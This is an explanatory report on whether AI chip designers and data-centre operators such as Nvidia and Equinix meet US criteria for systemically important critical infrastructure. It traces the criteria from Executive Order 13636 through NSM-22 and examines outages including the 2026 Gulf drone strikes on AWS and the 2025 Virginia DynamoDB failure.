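# Should AI chip designers and data-centre operators be designated systemically important critical infrastructure?

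## What designation means and which AI supply-chain firms are in question

Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, such as power grids and waterworks, whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy, or public health or safety. Since 2020, US policymakers have also tried to identify a much smaller group within it, called systemically important critical infrastructure, whose failure would spread nationally. Government agencies, banks and utilities now use AI for part of their work, which raises the question of whether the firms that supply AI belong in that smaller group. The firms in question are chip designers, above all Nvidia, and operators of the data centres where the chips run, such as Equinix.

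### The US definition and the 16 sectors

Congress wrote the definition of critical infrastructure that most US policy still uses in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section defines it as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or any combination of these. The definition depends only on the consequences of losing an asset, not on its owner's size or the likelihood of an attack. Because it includes virtual assets, software and designs can qualify as well as buildings. In the same law, Congress set a goal of keeping disruptions rare, brief, manageable and confined to a small area. AI suppliers differ a good deal in how easily they could meet that goal.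 An outage at one data centre may last hours and affect one region, whereas an advanced chip factory takes years to build.

Presidents have sorted critical infrastructure into 16 sectors by directive. Each sector has one or two federal agencies in charge of it, called sector risk management agencies (SRMAs). The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the following division of labour.

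| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| DHS with the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| DHS with the Department of Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Department of Defense | Defense industrial base |
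| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Department of the Treasury | Financial services |
| Department of Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created within DHS in 2018, coordinates all 16 sectors and acts for DHS in the ones that DHS leads. An SRMA brings together a council of government bodies for its sector, works with a matching council of companies, and helps write a security plan. CISA adds free services such as vulnerability scans and visits from security advisers. Most of this is voluntary, and owners decide what to spend on protection. It is hard to know how well it works, because federal auditors found in 2023 that only one SRMA, the Environmental Protection Agency, had procedures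 for tracking whether its efforts had any effect, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March 2025 DHS ended the legal protection under which companies and officials had met in confidence, and its successor, ANCHOR-CI, was not formed until mid-2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

Sector membership is starting to matter more because a rule that CISA planned to finish in autumn 2026 would require covered organisations in the 16 sectors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September*, 2026). Companies must work out for themselves whether they belong to a sector, which *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* (Brown, Brown and White, 2026) describes as a real difficulty.

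AI has no sector of its own, and this gap is the focus of *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Nvidia fits fairly easily into the information technology sector, which includes hardware as well as software and services, according to CISA's *Information Technology Sector* page. Data centres are harder to place. They fall under several sectors with different SRMAs, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report on AI infrastructure from the American Security Project, a think tank. If a building houses servers for a bank, a telephone company and a hospital, the Treasury leads for the bank, DHS for the telephone company and the health department for the hospital, but none of them leads for the building itself. Several 2026 proposals would create a new sector to close this gap.

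### Designating a sector, an entity or an asset

"Designation" can mean three different decisions, and arguments about AI often run them together.

Sector designation names a whole industry as critical infrastructure and puts a lead agency in charge of it. ARI describes a four-part test that CISA has proposed for new sectors: the members provide a common function, disrupting that function would be debilitating, existing rules leave risks across the sector poorly managed, and the industry would benefit from the coordination that designation brings. A sector could pass this test even if no single company's failure would have national consequences.

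Entity designation applies to individual organisations. National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden issued in April 2024, required CISA to identify systemically important entities (SIEs), meaning organisations that own, operate or control infrastructure whose disruption could cause cascading harm on a national scale. The criteria for choosing them date back to 2013. President Trump ordered a review of NSM-22 in March 2025, but in June 2026 the American Security Project still described it as the governing framework.

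Asset designation is narrower still and applies to a particular dam, substation or building. Its record in the United States is discouraging. According to the Congressional Research Service, the national database of assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco had listed its whole light-rail system as one asset, while New York had listed subway stations individually. Congress ordered a separate classified list of priority assets in 2007, and by May 2021 that list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier. CISA and others still told auditors that the results were of little use. Data centres would raise the same counting problem, since a cluster of buildings that a cloud company runs as one service could be one asset or dozens.

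A firm can belong to a critical sector without being critical itself. CISA's *Information Technology Sector* includes an undated list of the members of the sector's company council. Among them is SambaNova, a start-up that designs AI chips, alongside Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Intel. But *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that none of the start-ups making specialist AI chips had gained a significant market share. If SambaNova closed, its customers would be affected but the country as a whole would not. Nvidia is not on the list, so council membership is a poor guide to a firm's importance.

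A US "supply-chain risk" designation is a finding against a supplier, unlike a critical infrastructure designation. The Pentagon made such a finding against the AI developer Anthropic. A federal court in California ruled it unlawful in August 2026, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September.

### Protecting assets and keeping functions running

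US policy reflects two ideas of what protection is for: hardening the most important assets, and keeping a service going whatever happens to any particular asset, through spare capacity, contingency plans and alternative suppliers. The Congressional Research Service traces the tension between them to the Second World War, when Allied planners looked for the factories whose destruction would cripple the German war economy. The planners had persistent trouble identifying these factories, and successful raids often achieved less than hoped because production as a whole adapted.

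CISA moved towards the second approach in 2019, when it published a list of 55 national critical functions. *National Critical Functions* defines these as functions of government and the private sector so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would be debilitating. GAO, the congressional audit office, counts nine under "connect" (such as internet access), nine under "distribute" (such as moving electricity or cargo), 24 under "manage" (such as conducting elections) and 13 under "supply" (such as water). The list doesn't name AI or data centres, and the function closest to AI is providing information technology products and services.

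To work out which companies matter, CISA breaks each function down into the activities, systems and suppliers it depends on. Bob Kolasky, who then ran CISA's risk centre, reported in *Status Update on the National Critical Functions* (2021) that the agency had identified 294 primary and 1,059 secondary sub-functions by December 2021. Analysts then look for weaknesses that could turn a fault into a national problem, including three that are easy to find in the supply of AI: provision by few entities, dependence on a common technology, and geographic concentration.

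The choice between listing critical assets and identifying critical functions matters most for firms with many interchangeable sites. If a company runs the same service from twenty data centres and can move work between them, officials listing assets would have to protect all twenty or explain why one deserved more protection than the rest. Under the functional approach, they would ask how many sites could fail before customers noticed, and might conclude that the company was critical but no single building was.

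That conclusion holds only if the sites are interchangeable. Customers' data must already exist in more than one place, the other sites must have room, and no shared software fault can be able to stop them all at once. The American Security Project says that protecting against the most serious threats would require spreading important systems over data centres in the same region or hundreds of miles apart. It also reports that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, which gives companies little reason to leave expensive chips idle for an emergency, so a backup site may have no room when it is needed.

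A chip designer, by contrast, has offices, engineers and design files, but few physical sites whose destruction would immediately interrupt anything. An inventory of buildings would probably miss it, but an analysis of functions would quickly identify it because so many other firms depend on its products.

Federal policy still mixes the two approaches. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that a CISA strategy of October 2026 directs resources to the infrastructure whose disruption would have the most serious consequences and gives lower priority to general all-hazards preparation. This makes it more important to decide which AI suppliers, if any, are in that top group.

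### The AI supply chain

A chip designer decides how a processor works, writes much of the software needed to use it, and pays another company to manufacture it. The OECD cites a 2025 estimate that Nvidia held over 80% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs) used in AI, the chips that do most AI training. AMD is its closest direct rival in GPUs. Nvidia's position is partly due to CUDA, its programming software, which has become close to an industry standard, so customers who change chips may also have to change their code. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips, but they have mostly made them available only through their own services. Nvidia's lead is smaller in China, where it had an estimated 54% of the AI chip market in 2025 and Huawei had 28%.

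The foundry controls the factories and the process that turn the design into a physical chip. This stage is even more concentrated. In 2024, Taiwan's TSMC had more than 60% of the world's contract chip manufacturing and about 90% of it for the most advanced chips. Its leaders say 99% of AI chips are made with its technology. Samsung is second by revenue, and Intel has begun large-scale production of advanced chips in the United States. Foundries in turn depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the lithography machines that the newest chips require. Nvidia therefore depends on companies that a US designation of Nvidia would not cover.

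Server makers such as Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro build the processors into machines with memory, networking, power supplies and cooling. They control assembly and some of the low-level software. Their customers can usually find another company to build a similar machine, though a shortage of Nvidia's chips would affect all the builders at once. A memory shortage could also delay production, because SK Hynix reportedly has more than half of the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need.

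The data-centre owner provides the building, the electricity connection, the cooling and the physical security. Some owners are cloud companies that build for themselves. Others, including Equinix and Digital Realty, are colocation providers, which rent space, power, cooling and network connections to customers who bring their own computers. A lost site is hard to replace because of the power it needs. The American Security Project estimates that 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, and names limited power supply as the main constraint on construction.

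A cloud provider rents out the computing itself. AWS, Microsoft and Google are the largest in the United States. They own the servers and run the software that assigns work to them, in buildings that they own or lease, sometimes from colocation providers. If the cooling fails in a colocation building, the operator can repair it but cannot move the customers' work elsewhere, because the computers and their software belong to the customers. Customers who have paid for a second site can switch to it, and the others wait. A cloud provider may be able to move the work to another building without the customer doing anything. But it runs common software across many buildings, and a mistake in that software can disable sites that have no physical fault.

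The last layer consists of AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models and control access to them. ARI warns that a flaw in one model can spread to many products because a handful of companies build the models others rely on. Some firms operate in several layers. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents out computing and trains its own models, so designating Google as an entity would cover four layers, while designating Equinix would cover only one.

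Disruption at a chip designer would cause harm more slowly than disruption at a data-centre operator. If Nvidia stopped shipping chips, those already installed would keep working, and the damage would build over months as orders went unfilled and support lapsed. A data centre that lost power would stop working within minutes unless backup supplies took over.

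## The United States' criteria for systemically important entities, 2013 to 2026

The federal government has kept a confidential list of the country's most important infrastructure since 2013, and presidents, officials and members of Congress have drafted several versions of its criteria. The wording matters for AI suppliers because a test written for banks and power companies may cover a data-centre operator but not a chip designer. Two versions took effect, one in a 2013 executive order and the other in a 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-22. Congress considered three others in between but enacted none.

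### The 2013 test and its exception for technology

President Obama set up the list in section 9 of Executive Order 13636, *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013). He gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 150 days to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident "could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects" on public health or safety, economic security or national security.

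Section 9's test is harder to meet than the general definition of critical infrastructure, which requires only a debilitating impact from any cause. Section 9 requires a catastrophe that a cyber incident could cause. A data centre that a flood could destroy but hackers could only slow down would not qualify. Section 9 is more generous in one respect, because a catastrophe confined to one region is enough. A group of data centres on which a single region depended could have qualified, even if losing them would not have affected the rest of the country.

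Obama also exempted much of the technology industry, without giving a reason in the order. Under section 9, the Secretary "shall not identify any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services". An AI processor sold to a data-centre owner is a commercial information technology product on any ordinary reading, so section 9 appears to exclude it. The exemption does not cover commercial services, such as the computing that a cloud provider rents to a bank, or the buildings, electricity connections and cooling that make up most of what a colocation provider sells. Data-centre operators could therefore be listed from the start, while chip designers were largely excluded.

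Being on the list had modest consequences. DHS had to notify owners and operators confidentially, give them its reasons and let them ask it to reconsider. Their staff got priority for security clearances. Agencies had to report to the president each year on how many listed companies took part in a voluntary cybersecurity programme, and regulators had to take the list into account when they reviewed whether their rules were strong enough. The order gave regulators no new powers, so an agency that found its rules too weak had to use its existing authority or ask for more.

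### Lessons from the asset lists

Section 9 came after a decade in which DHS had tried to list critical assets and largely failed. The best-known example is its national database, which reached 77,069 entries in 2006 and included petting zoos. From 2004 onwards, DHS had asked states and territories for nominations without standardising how they collected the data. According to the Congressional Research Service, DHS's inspector general found many assets "whose criticality is not readily apparent" and no assurance that the truly critical ones were included. The second fault was more serious because officials can shorten a list that is too long, but they cannot rely on one that may have missed a major dam.

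In 2007 Congress ordered a classified list limited to assets whose loss would cause catastrophic national or regional effects, a threshold similar to the one Obama later used. From 2009 DHS judged nominations against thresholds for four kinds of harm: deaths, economic loss, the length of any mass evacuation, and damage to national security. Auditors reported in 2013 that the process had improved but that DHS kept changing its criteria and forms. Some states stopped taking part because of the cost, and several said they lacked the expertise to model how the failure of a complex system would spread.

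A method like this would be even harder to apply to AI infrastructure. A data-centre outage would not force a city to evacuate, and any deaths would be indirect, for example at a hospital that could not reach its records. Officials would have to rely mostly on estimates of economic loss. A state government cannot see the chains of customers through which those losses would be traced, and even a colocation provider may not know what its tenants' computers are doing.

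An advisory list can also acquire legal force. In March 2020 CISA published advisory guidelines on which workers were essential to critical infrastructure, to help states decide whom to exempt from pandemic closures. Some states incorporated the guidelines into their own rules by reference, and some business leaders cited them as authority for staying open. A list of systemically important firms could likewise come to be treated as binding once regulators, insurers or procurement officers began to use it.

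### The Solarium Commission and the 2021 bills

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission coined the phrase "systemically important critical infrastructure", according to IST, a think tank that works on security and technology. Congress created the commission in 2018 to work out a strategy against serious cyberattacks. In March 2020, the commission proposed that Congress give the operators behind national critical functions their own legal status, with more government help and more security obligations than other companies had. Section 9 had provided a little of this help but had imposed no such obligations.

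Senators Angus King, Mike Rounds and Ben Sasse turned the idea into a bill in July 2021, the U.S. Senate's *Defense of United States Infrastructure Act of 2021* (2021). It would have let the Secretary of Homeland Security designate "entities", after developing criteria that took four things into account:

- how likely it was that disrupting or compromising the entity could have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety
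- how far damage or unauthorised access would disrupt other critical infrastructure or impede a national critical function
- how much the country's cybersecurity would gain from closer joint risk management between the entity and the government
- how far a compromise could spread through the "cyber ecosystem" or across several sectors

The word "catastrophic" and the exemption for technology were both gone. The fourth consideration fits a technology supplier best. An attacker who tampers with widely used software or firmware can reach thousands of customers without disrupting the company that made it. Nvidia could stay open and profitable while such an attack spread through its software or firmware. A colocation provider is less exposed to this kind of attack because its customers bring their own machines and software, though an intruder who gained control of its power or cooling systems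 could still shut those machines down.

The senators' bill left the consequences of designation to be decided later. DHS would have had a year to complete its first list, and would have had to send Congress plans assessing possible benefits and burdens. One possible benefit was protection from liability for damage caused by a cyber incident, for companies that met agreed security standards. The possible burdens included performance standards, new regulations and mandatory incident reports. A company would have learned of its designation within 90 days. Companies would have had good reason to be wary, because the bill left their duties undefined and set out no procedure for contesting designation.

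Representative John Katko's *Securing Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in October 2021, would have given companies more protection. CISA's director would have made a preliminary determination, notified the owner and invited further information. The determination would have become final after 30 days unless that information changed the director's mind. CISA would have restricted access to the list to officials who needed it for their work, and sent updates to Congress. Owners who agreed to coordinate with CISA would have had priority access to its resources, and CISA would have encouraged them to join voluntary monitoring programmes.

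Unlike King's bill, Katko's would have had CISA designate an "element" of critical infrastructure, such as a facility or system. CISA's criteria would have covered the effect of losing that element or its whole category. CISA could therefore have designated only a few heavily connected Equinix buildings. This approach suits Nvidia poorly, because no single Nvidia facility is as important as the company. The bill also left out King's consideration about compromises that spread through the cyber ecosystem, which would have been the easiest way to include a chip designer.

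### CISA's three criteria

CISA began identifying systemically important entities without waiting for either bill. In autumn 2021 its director, Jen Easterly, told an audience at the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the agency was classifying entities by "economic centrality, network centrality and logical dominance in the national critical functions", according to Executive Gov's *Jen Easterly*. CISA called these firms "primary systemically important entities", or "Pisces". Easterly conceded that without legislation CISA could neither reward firms that met security standards nor penalise those that did not. PubKGroup's *CISA working on identifying critical infrastructure in advance of legislation* also reports that only Congress could attach "benefits and burdens" to the status.

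CISA does not appear to have published definitions of the three criteria, so applying them to AI suppliers involves some guesswork. Economic centrality presumably refers to how much other economic activity depends on a firm or function. Prier, Strong and Welburn (2023) calculated a multiplier for each function, a measure of how strongly it is tied to the rest of the economy, in *Interdependence Across the National Critical Functions*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. The functions near the top included operating core communications networks, providing capital markets, providing radio broadcasting, and educating and training people.

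The ranking by economic ties includes education, which matters enormously to an economy over twenty years, but few businesses would fail if schools closed for a week. Such a ranking therefore mixes functions whose loss is an emergency with functions whose loss does slow damage. Nvidia would probably score well on economic centrality because so much investment depends on its products, but a week's interruption in its shipments would do little immediate harm.

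Network centrality is easier to interpret. In the study of networks, a central point is one with many connections, or one through which many routes pass. A large colocation site, where telephone companies, cloud providers and banks connect their equipment to one another, fits this definition, but Nvidia does not fit it very well because its chips keep working when the company is offline.

"Logical dominance" is the vaguest of the three. Engineers use "logical" to describe a system's software rather than its physical equipment, so the phrase may mean control over the software a function runs on. On that reading, it would fit Nvidia, whose CUDA software much of the AI industry uses, and the large cloud providers, whose software runs many sites at once. A company that rents out data-centre space, such as Equinix, would score low. If these readings are right, CISA's criteria could have identified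 both chip designers and data-centre operators, though for different reasons, and a single score that averaged the three could have missed both.

### Langevin's 2022 amendment

Representative Jim Langevin of Rhode Island proposed the most detailed version in July 2022, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 117–54* (Langevin, 2022) would have given DHS 12 months to write criteria and procedures, and then required it to designate entities. DHS would have had to consider the consequences for national critical functions if something under a company's control failed, the company's capacity to work with CISA on day-to-day operations, how much national security would gain from that work, and the company's "role and prominence within critical supply chains". It could also have added other factors of its choosing.

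The supply-chain consideration is the clearest basis in any of the US texts for designating a chip designer, because it would have allowed DHS to weigh what a company supplied to others as well as what it ran itself. Nvidia would still have had to count as a "critical infrastructure entity" before DHS could designate it, but that is fairly easy to argue because Nvidia is in the information technology sector.

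Capacity to collaborate is an odder test, because it concerns a company's usefulness as a partner rather than the harm its failure would cause. If two firms were equally important, the one with the larger and more skilled security team would have been the better candidate. This makes some sense if CISA can work closely with only a limited number of companies. But important firms with weak security arguably need the government's attention most, and under Langevin's criteria that weakness could have moved them down the list.

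Langevin capped the list at 200 entities. After four years DHS could have raised the cap by up to half, to 300, but it would then have had to wait another four years to change it again. Spread evenly, 200 places would give each of the 16 sectors 12 or 13. A cap like this forces officials to rank companies, which the compilers of the asset database never had to do. Designating Nvidia, Equinix and three cloud providers would have taken places that might otherwise have gone to banks, telephone companies or utilities.

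Companies would have had stronger legal rights than under either of the 2021 bills. DHS would have had to notify a company within 30 days and explain its decision. The company could have presented evidence against designation and, if that failed, gone to the federal district court in Washington. It could also have contested a decision to remove the status, which suggests Langevin expected some companies to want it. The appeal clause refers to the designation of a "facility, system, or asset", although the rest of the text designates whole entities. An operator with dozens of data centres might have used this mismatch to argue that only some of them were important enough to designate.

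Designated companies' main obligation would have been to report on their supply chains. Within two years DHS would have had to set reporting requirements, which could have included identifying the suppliers, technologies and services a company depended on, naming the third parties behind them, and describing how the company managed the risks. If a company already gave another regulator substantially the same information, DHS would have had to accept that report. The government could have learned a good deal about AI suppliers from these reports without designating any of those suppliers. If forty designated banks, hospitals and utilities had each named the same cloud provider, and that provider had named Nvidia, officials could have seen how far the dependence went, which Section 9 gave them no comparable way to do.

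In return, designated companies would have received intelligence. DHS would have had to identify the technologies, components and services that many of them shared, and where a hostile state might attack to cause widespread disruption. The Director of National Intelligence would have had to pass on information about a credible threat to a particular company within five days, or within 24 hours if the threat was imminent, unless withholding it served national security. Designated companies would also have had priority for technical help and a part in emergency exercises. Langevin asked for a study of performance benchmarks that might later set a common minimum, but did not include any binding security standards.

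The amendment did not become law. It is unclear whose opposition was decisive, but companies' main objection at the time is well documented. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Building Resilience and Reducing Systemic Risk to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), published two months after the amendment, warned that a second layer of rules for companies already under federal supervision would probably be conflicting and ineffective. The committee thanked experts from firms including JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, Southern Company and Lumen for their help, all plausible candidates for designation. CISA's own efforts also drew "scrutiny from several industry groups", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA risk management center plans to work with private sector partners*. The proposal lost two of its leading advocates when Langevin and Katko left Congress in January 2023.

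The complaint about duplicate rules is much weaker for AI suppliers than for banks, because federal regulators already examine how large banks manage cyber risks but no agency supervises Nvidia or Equinix in a comparable way. The advisory committee recommended that CISA seek new authority over important entities that had no federal oversight.

### From advice to the 2024 memorandum

The same committee proposed a definition that would probably have left AI suppliers out. It defined systemically important entities as those "with primary responsibility for operating National Critical Functions", where an impact on them would put the whole function at risk. This covers a bank that makes payments or a company that moves electricity, but not a firm that sells them chips or rents them space, at least for those functions. The committee treated such firms as vendors, and advised CISA to consider how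 to engage them after it had designated the operators. It also stressed the shortcomings of the section 9 list and wanted the new list to replace it.

CISA accepted these recommendations in part. In its March 2023 reply, *Formal Response to September 2022 Recommendations*, Easterly (2023) reported that Congress had funded an office for systemically important entities. She promised that CISA would work on identifying the first of them by 30 September 2023, but did not say whether it would adopt the committee's definition. She noted that the White House was rewriting the main presidential directive on critical infrastructure and that the result would affect what CISA could do.

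President Biden issued the new directive, *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, in April 2024 (Biden, 2024). It defines systemically important entities as organisations that "own, operate, or otherwise control" infrastructure that is a priority because its disruption or malfunction could cause "nationally significant and cascading negative impacts". The memorandum applies to all hazards, so floods and supply-chain failures now count as well as cyberattacks. The harm no longer has to be catastrophic, but it has to be national and cascading. A severe outage confined to one region would therefore not qualify, although it would have met the 2013 test.

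| Text | What officials would name | Harm they would look for | Wording that matters most for AI suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13636, section 9 (2013) | Infrastructure | Catastrophic regional or national effects of a cyber incident | Excludes commercial IT products and consumer IT services |
| King's bill (2021) | Entities | Debilitating effects | Compromise spreading through the "cyber ecosystem" |
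| Katko's bill (2021) | Elements of infrastructure | Debilitating effects | Disruption of a whole category of infrastructure |
| Langevin's amendment (2022) | Up to 200 entities | Consequences for national critical functions | Role in "critical supply chains" |
| NSM-22 (2024) | Organisations | Nationally significant and cascading effects | Must "own, operate, or otherwise control" infrastructure |

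Biden left the method to CISA and the other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) points out that the memorandum contains no standard measures for ranking assets, no deadline for the list and no mention of the 55 national critical functions. CISA had built its three criteria around those functions and could keep using them, but the memorandum didn't require it to. The sector agencies that propose names for the list could also each use a different approach. Inconsistent approaches among the states had caused DHS trouble with their nominations twenty years earlier.

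The list is not public. The widely reported figure of about 500 entities refers to the older section 9 list. Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024) reports that a senior official gave reporters that figure when Biden signed the memorandum, and said the government was reviewing the section 9 list again with the private sector. The new list could be longer or shorter. A list of 500 would be two and a half times Langevin's cap, leaving more room for technology firms.

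Secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since attackers could use a published list to choose targets. But it also means that customers and investors cannot know whether a supplier is on the list, and outside researchers cannot check whether CISA has overlooked an important one.

Under the memorandum, agencies are to use the list to decide who gets information, technical help and other resources first, and regulators are to consider it, "where appropriate", when they apply risk-management requirements. The second use was new in tone. In the same document, Biden wrote that voluntary measures had reduced risk but that "more must be done", and he told agencies with regulatory powers to set minimum requirements. Being listed could therefore lead to stricter rules for a bank, whose regulators already have those powers, but it would have little effect on Nvidia or Equinix unless Congress gave an agency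 authority over them.

Banks seem to have been satisfied with this arrangement. Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association said the changes would help avoid duplication and fit designations to the risks financial firms face, according to American Banker's *Biden orders spy agencies to share more cyber-threat intel with banks*.

### Whether the technology exclusion still applies

Biden neither repeated nor repealed the 2013 exemption for technology. He rescinded Presidential Policy Directive 21, a companion to Executive Order 13636 that Obama had signed on the same day, but left the order in place. He also provided that the new list would satisfy the requirement to produce a section 9 list, as CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* confirms.

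A company that wanted to stay off the list could argue that, if one list now serves both purposes, it must comply with section 9, which forbids the Secretary to identify commercial information technology products. By the same reasoning, the company would keep its rights under section 9 to a confidential notice, an explanation and a reconsideration, none of which appears in the memorandum.

There are two good replies. First, the prohibition applies to identifications "under this section", meaning section 9, whereas CISA identifies systemically important entities under the memorandum. CISA could therefore keep a longer list and treat the entries that comply with section 9 as the section 9 list. Second, the prohibition concerns products and services, while the memorandum concerns organisations, so CISA could name Nvidia without naming any of its chips. However, it would struggle to explain Nvidia's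 importance without mentioning them.

The exclusion probably does not bind CISA today, but an agency or company that wants to avoid the question could still cite it. A court is unlikely to decide whether it is binding, because the order and the memorandum both state that they are not intended to create rights that a company could enforce.

The requirement to own, operate or control infrastructure is a greater obstacle for chip designers. Once Nvidia has sold a processor, the customer owns and operates it. CISA would have to argue either that Nvidia controls infrastructure in some other way, perhaps through the software and updates its customers need, or that Nvidia's designs and software are themselves infrastructure. The second argument has some support, because the statutory definition includes virtual systems and assets, and the memorandum's definition of an asset extends to information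 and processes, but nobody has tested it publicly. Equinix meets the requirement because it operates physical sites and owns many of them. The 2013 exclusion never covered those sites, so CISA would only have to decide whether losing them would do enough damage.

### The list since March 2025

CISA has repeatedly fallen behind schedule on the list. It aimed to identify the first entities by September 2023. According to Executive Gov's *CISA Working to Identify Systemically Important Entities*, more than a year later it was still waiting for the sector agencies' risk plans, which were due in October 2024. It would use those plans for a cross-sector assessment and then for the list.

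CISA's choice of starting point may not have helped. Easterly said the first work would cover schools, hospitals and water systems, which she called "target rich, cyber poor", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA to begin work identifying systemically important entities*. These organisations suffer many attacks and have little money to defend themselves, so there is a good case for helping them, but very few could cause a cascading national failure. The programme was meant for the most consequential organisations, and CISA was starting with the most vulnerable, a group that has little overlap with the first. Nvidia and the large data-centre companies, by contrast, have ample resources, and many others depend on them.

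President Trump then put the whole framework under review with Executive Order 14239 in March 2025. The order called on state and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness, and directed the National Security Advisor to draw up policy documents to carry this out. Those documents were still not available in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, which continued to describe the list as part of federal policy. NSM-22 was still the governing framework in June 2026, so its provisions on systemically important entities appear to remain in force. It is not publicly known whether CISA has completed a list under them.

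DHS also made the work harder in March 2025 by ending the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, the framework for confidential meetings. Executive Order 13636 requires the Secretary to consult the council, among other bodies, when identifying infrastructure under section 9. Until ANCHOR-CI replaced the council, companies had less protection if they told the government which suppliers they could not do without.

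The shift towards the states raises a further problem for AI suppliers, because the dependencies that make them important mostly lie outside any one state's borders. A state can judge which bridge or waterworks matters most to its residents, but it is much less able to judge a chip designer with customers around the world, or a data centre in Virginia whose failure would stop a service in Oregon. Several states told federal auditors that they could not model even the complex systems within their own borders.

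## What happens when a data centre fails: the Gulf strikes, the AWS outage and the CME halt

Three recent failures help show whether losing a data centre causes the national, cascading harm that NSM-22 requires for designation. In October 2025 a software fault stopped services in AWS's Virginia region. A month later a cooling failure in Illinois halted trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. The Gulf sites were still out of service months later. The CME halt lasted about ten hours but disrupted business in more countries. None of the three failures was a cyberattack, so none would have counted under the 2013 test.

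### The Gulf strikes

AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which are separate sites in the same area that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. The strikes took out two of the UAE region's three zones at once, so the standard plan of keeping a spare copy in a neighbouring zone failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

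AWS said in a 2 March status update, reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and another had struck close to one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged structures and cut power, and in some cases water used to fight fires caused further damage. Storage, databases and rented computers in both regions became unreliable. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on these services.

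The outage quickly affected bank customers. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank announced on 2 March that its mobile app and contact centre were unavailable, and sent people to its branches for urgent transactions. This did little to help the many manual workers who receive wages and send money home by phone, as IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* pointed out. Emirates NBD, another large bank, had trouble with its phone banking. Some companies recovered within days. The ride-hailing firm Careem was fully operational by 3 March, and the financial technology firms Sarwa and Hubpay restored their main functions, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*.

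The data centres did not recover. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones, including one it had described in March as operating normally. In September, more than 130 services in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and only five had been restored in each (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*). Sentivel still listed both regions as out in November.

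Most customers got their services back by moving them elsewhere. AWS told customers to rebuild in other regions, using backups or whatever data they could still reach, and it suspended billing. Estimates of the cost are poor. Yahoo Finance's *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers* repeats a Forbes figure of about $150 million in customer credits, which Amazon does not appear to have confirmed. That figure excludes the wrecked equipment and the customers' own losses.

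In the UAE, the loss of one supplier's buildings disrupted at least two banks and several other firms at the same time. This is the kind of spreading harm that NSM-22 describes, although the recoveries that the press reported happened within days.

### The AWS outage in Virginia

The Virginia outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* traces it to the software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that customers and many of AWS's own services use.

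Programs look up DynamoDB's address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. One AWS program regularly writes a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three independent copies of a second program, each in a different zone, apply the plan. That night one copy ran unusually slowly and overwrote a new plan with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted that old plan, which was now in use. This left the directory entry blank, and the software could not repair it. AWS ran three copies so that updates would continue if one failed, but the fault came from two of them working at the same time.

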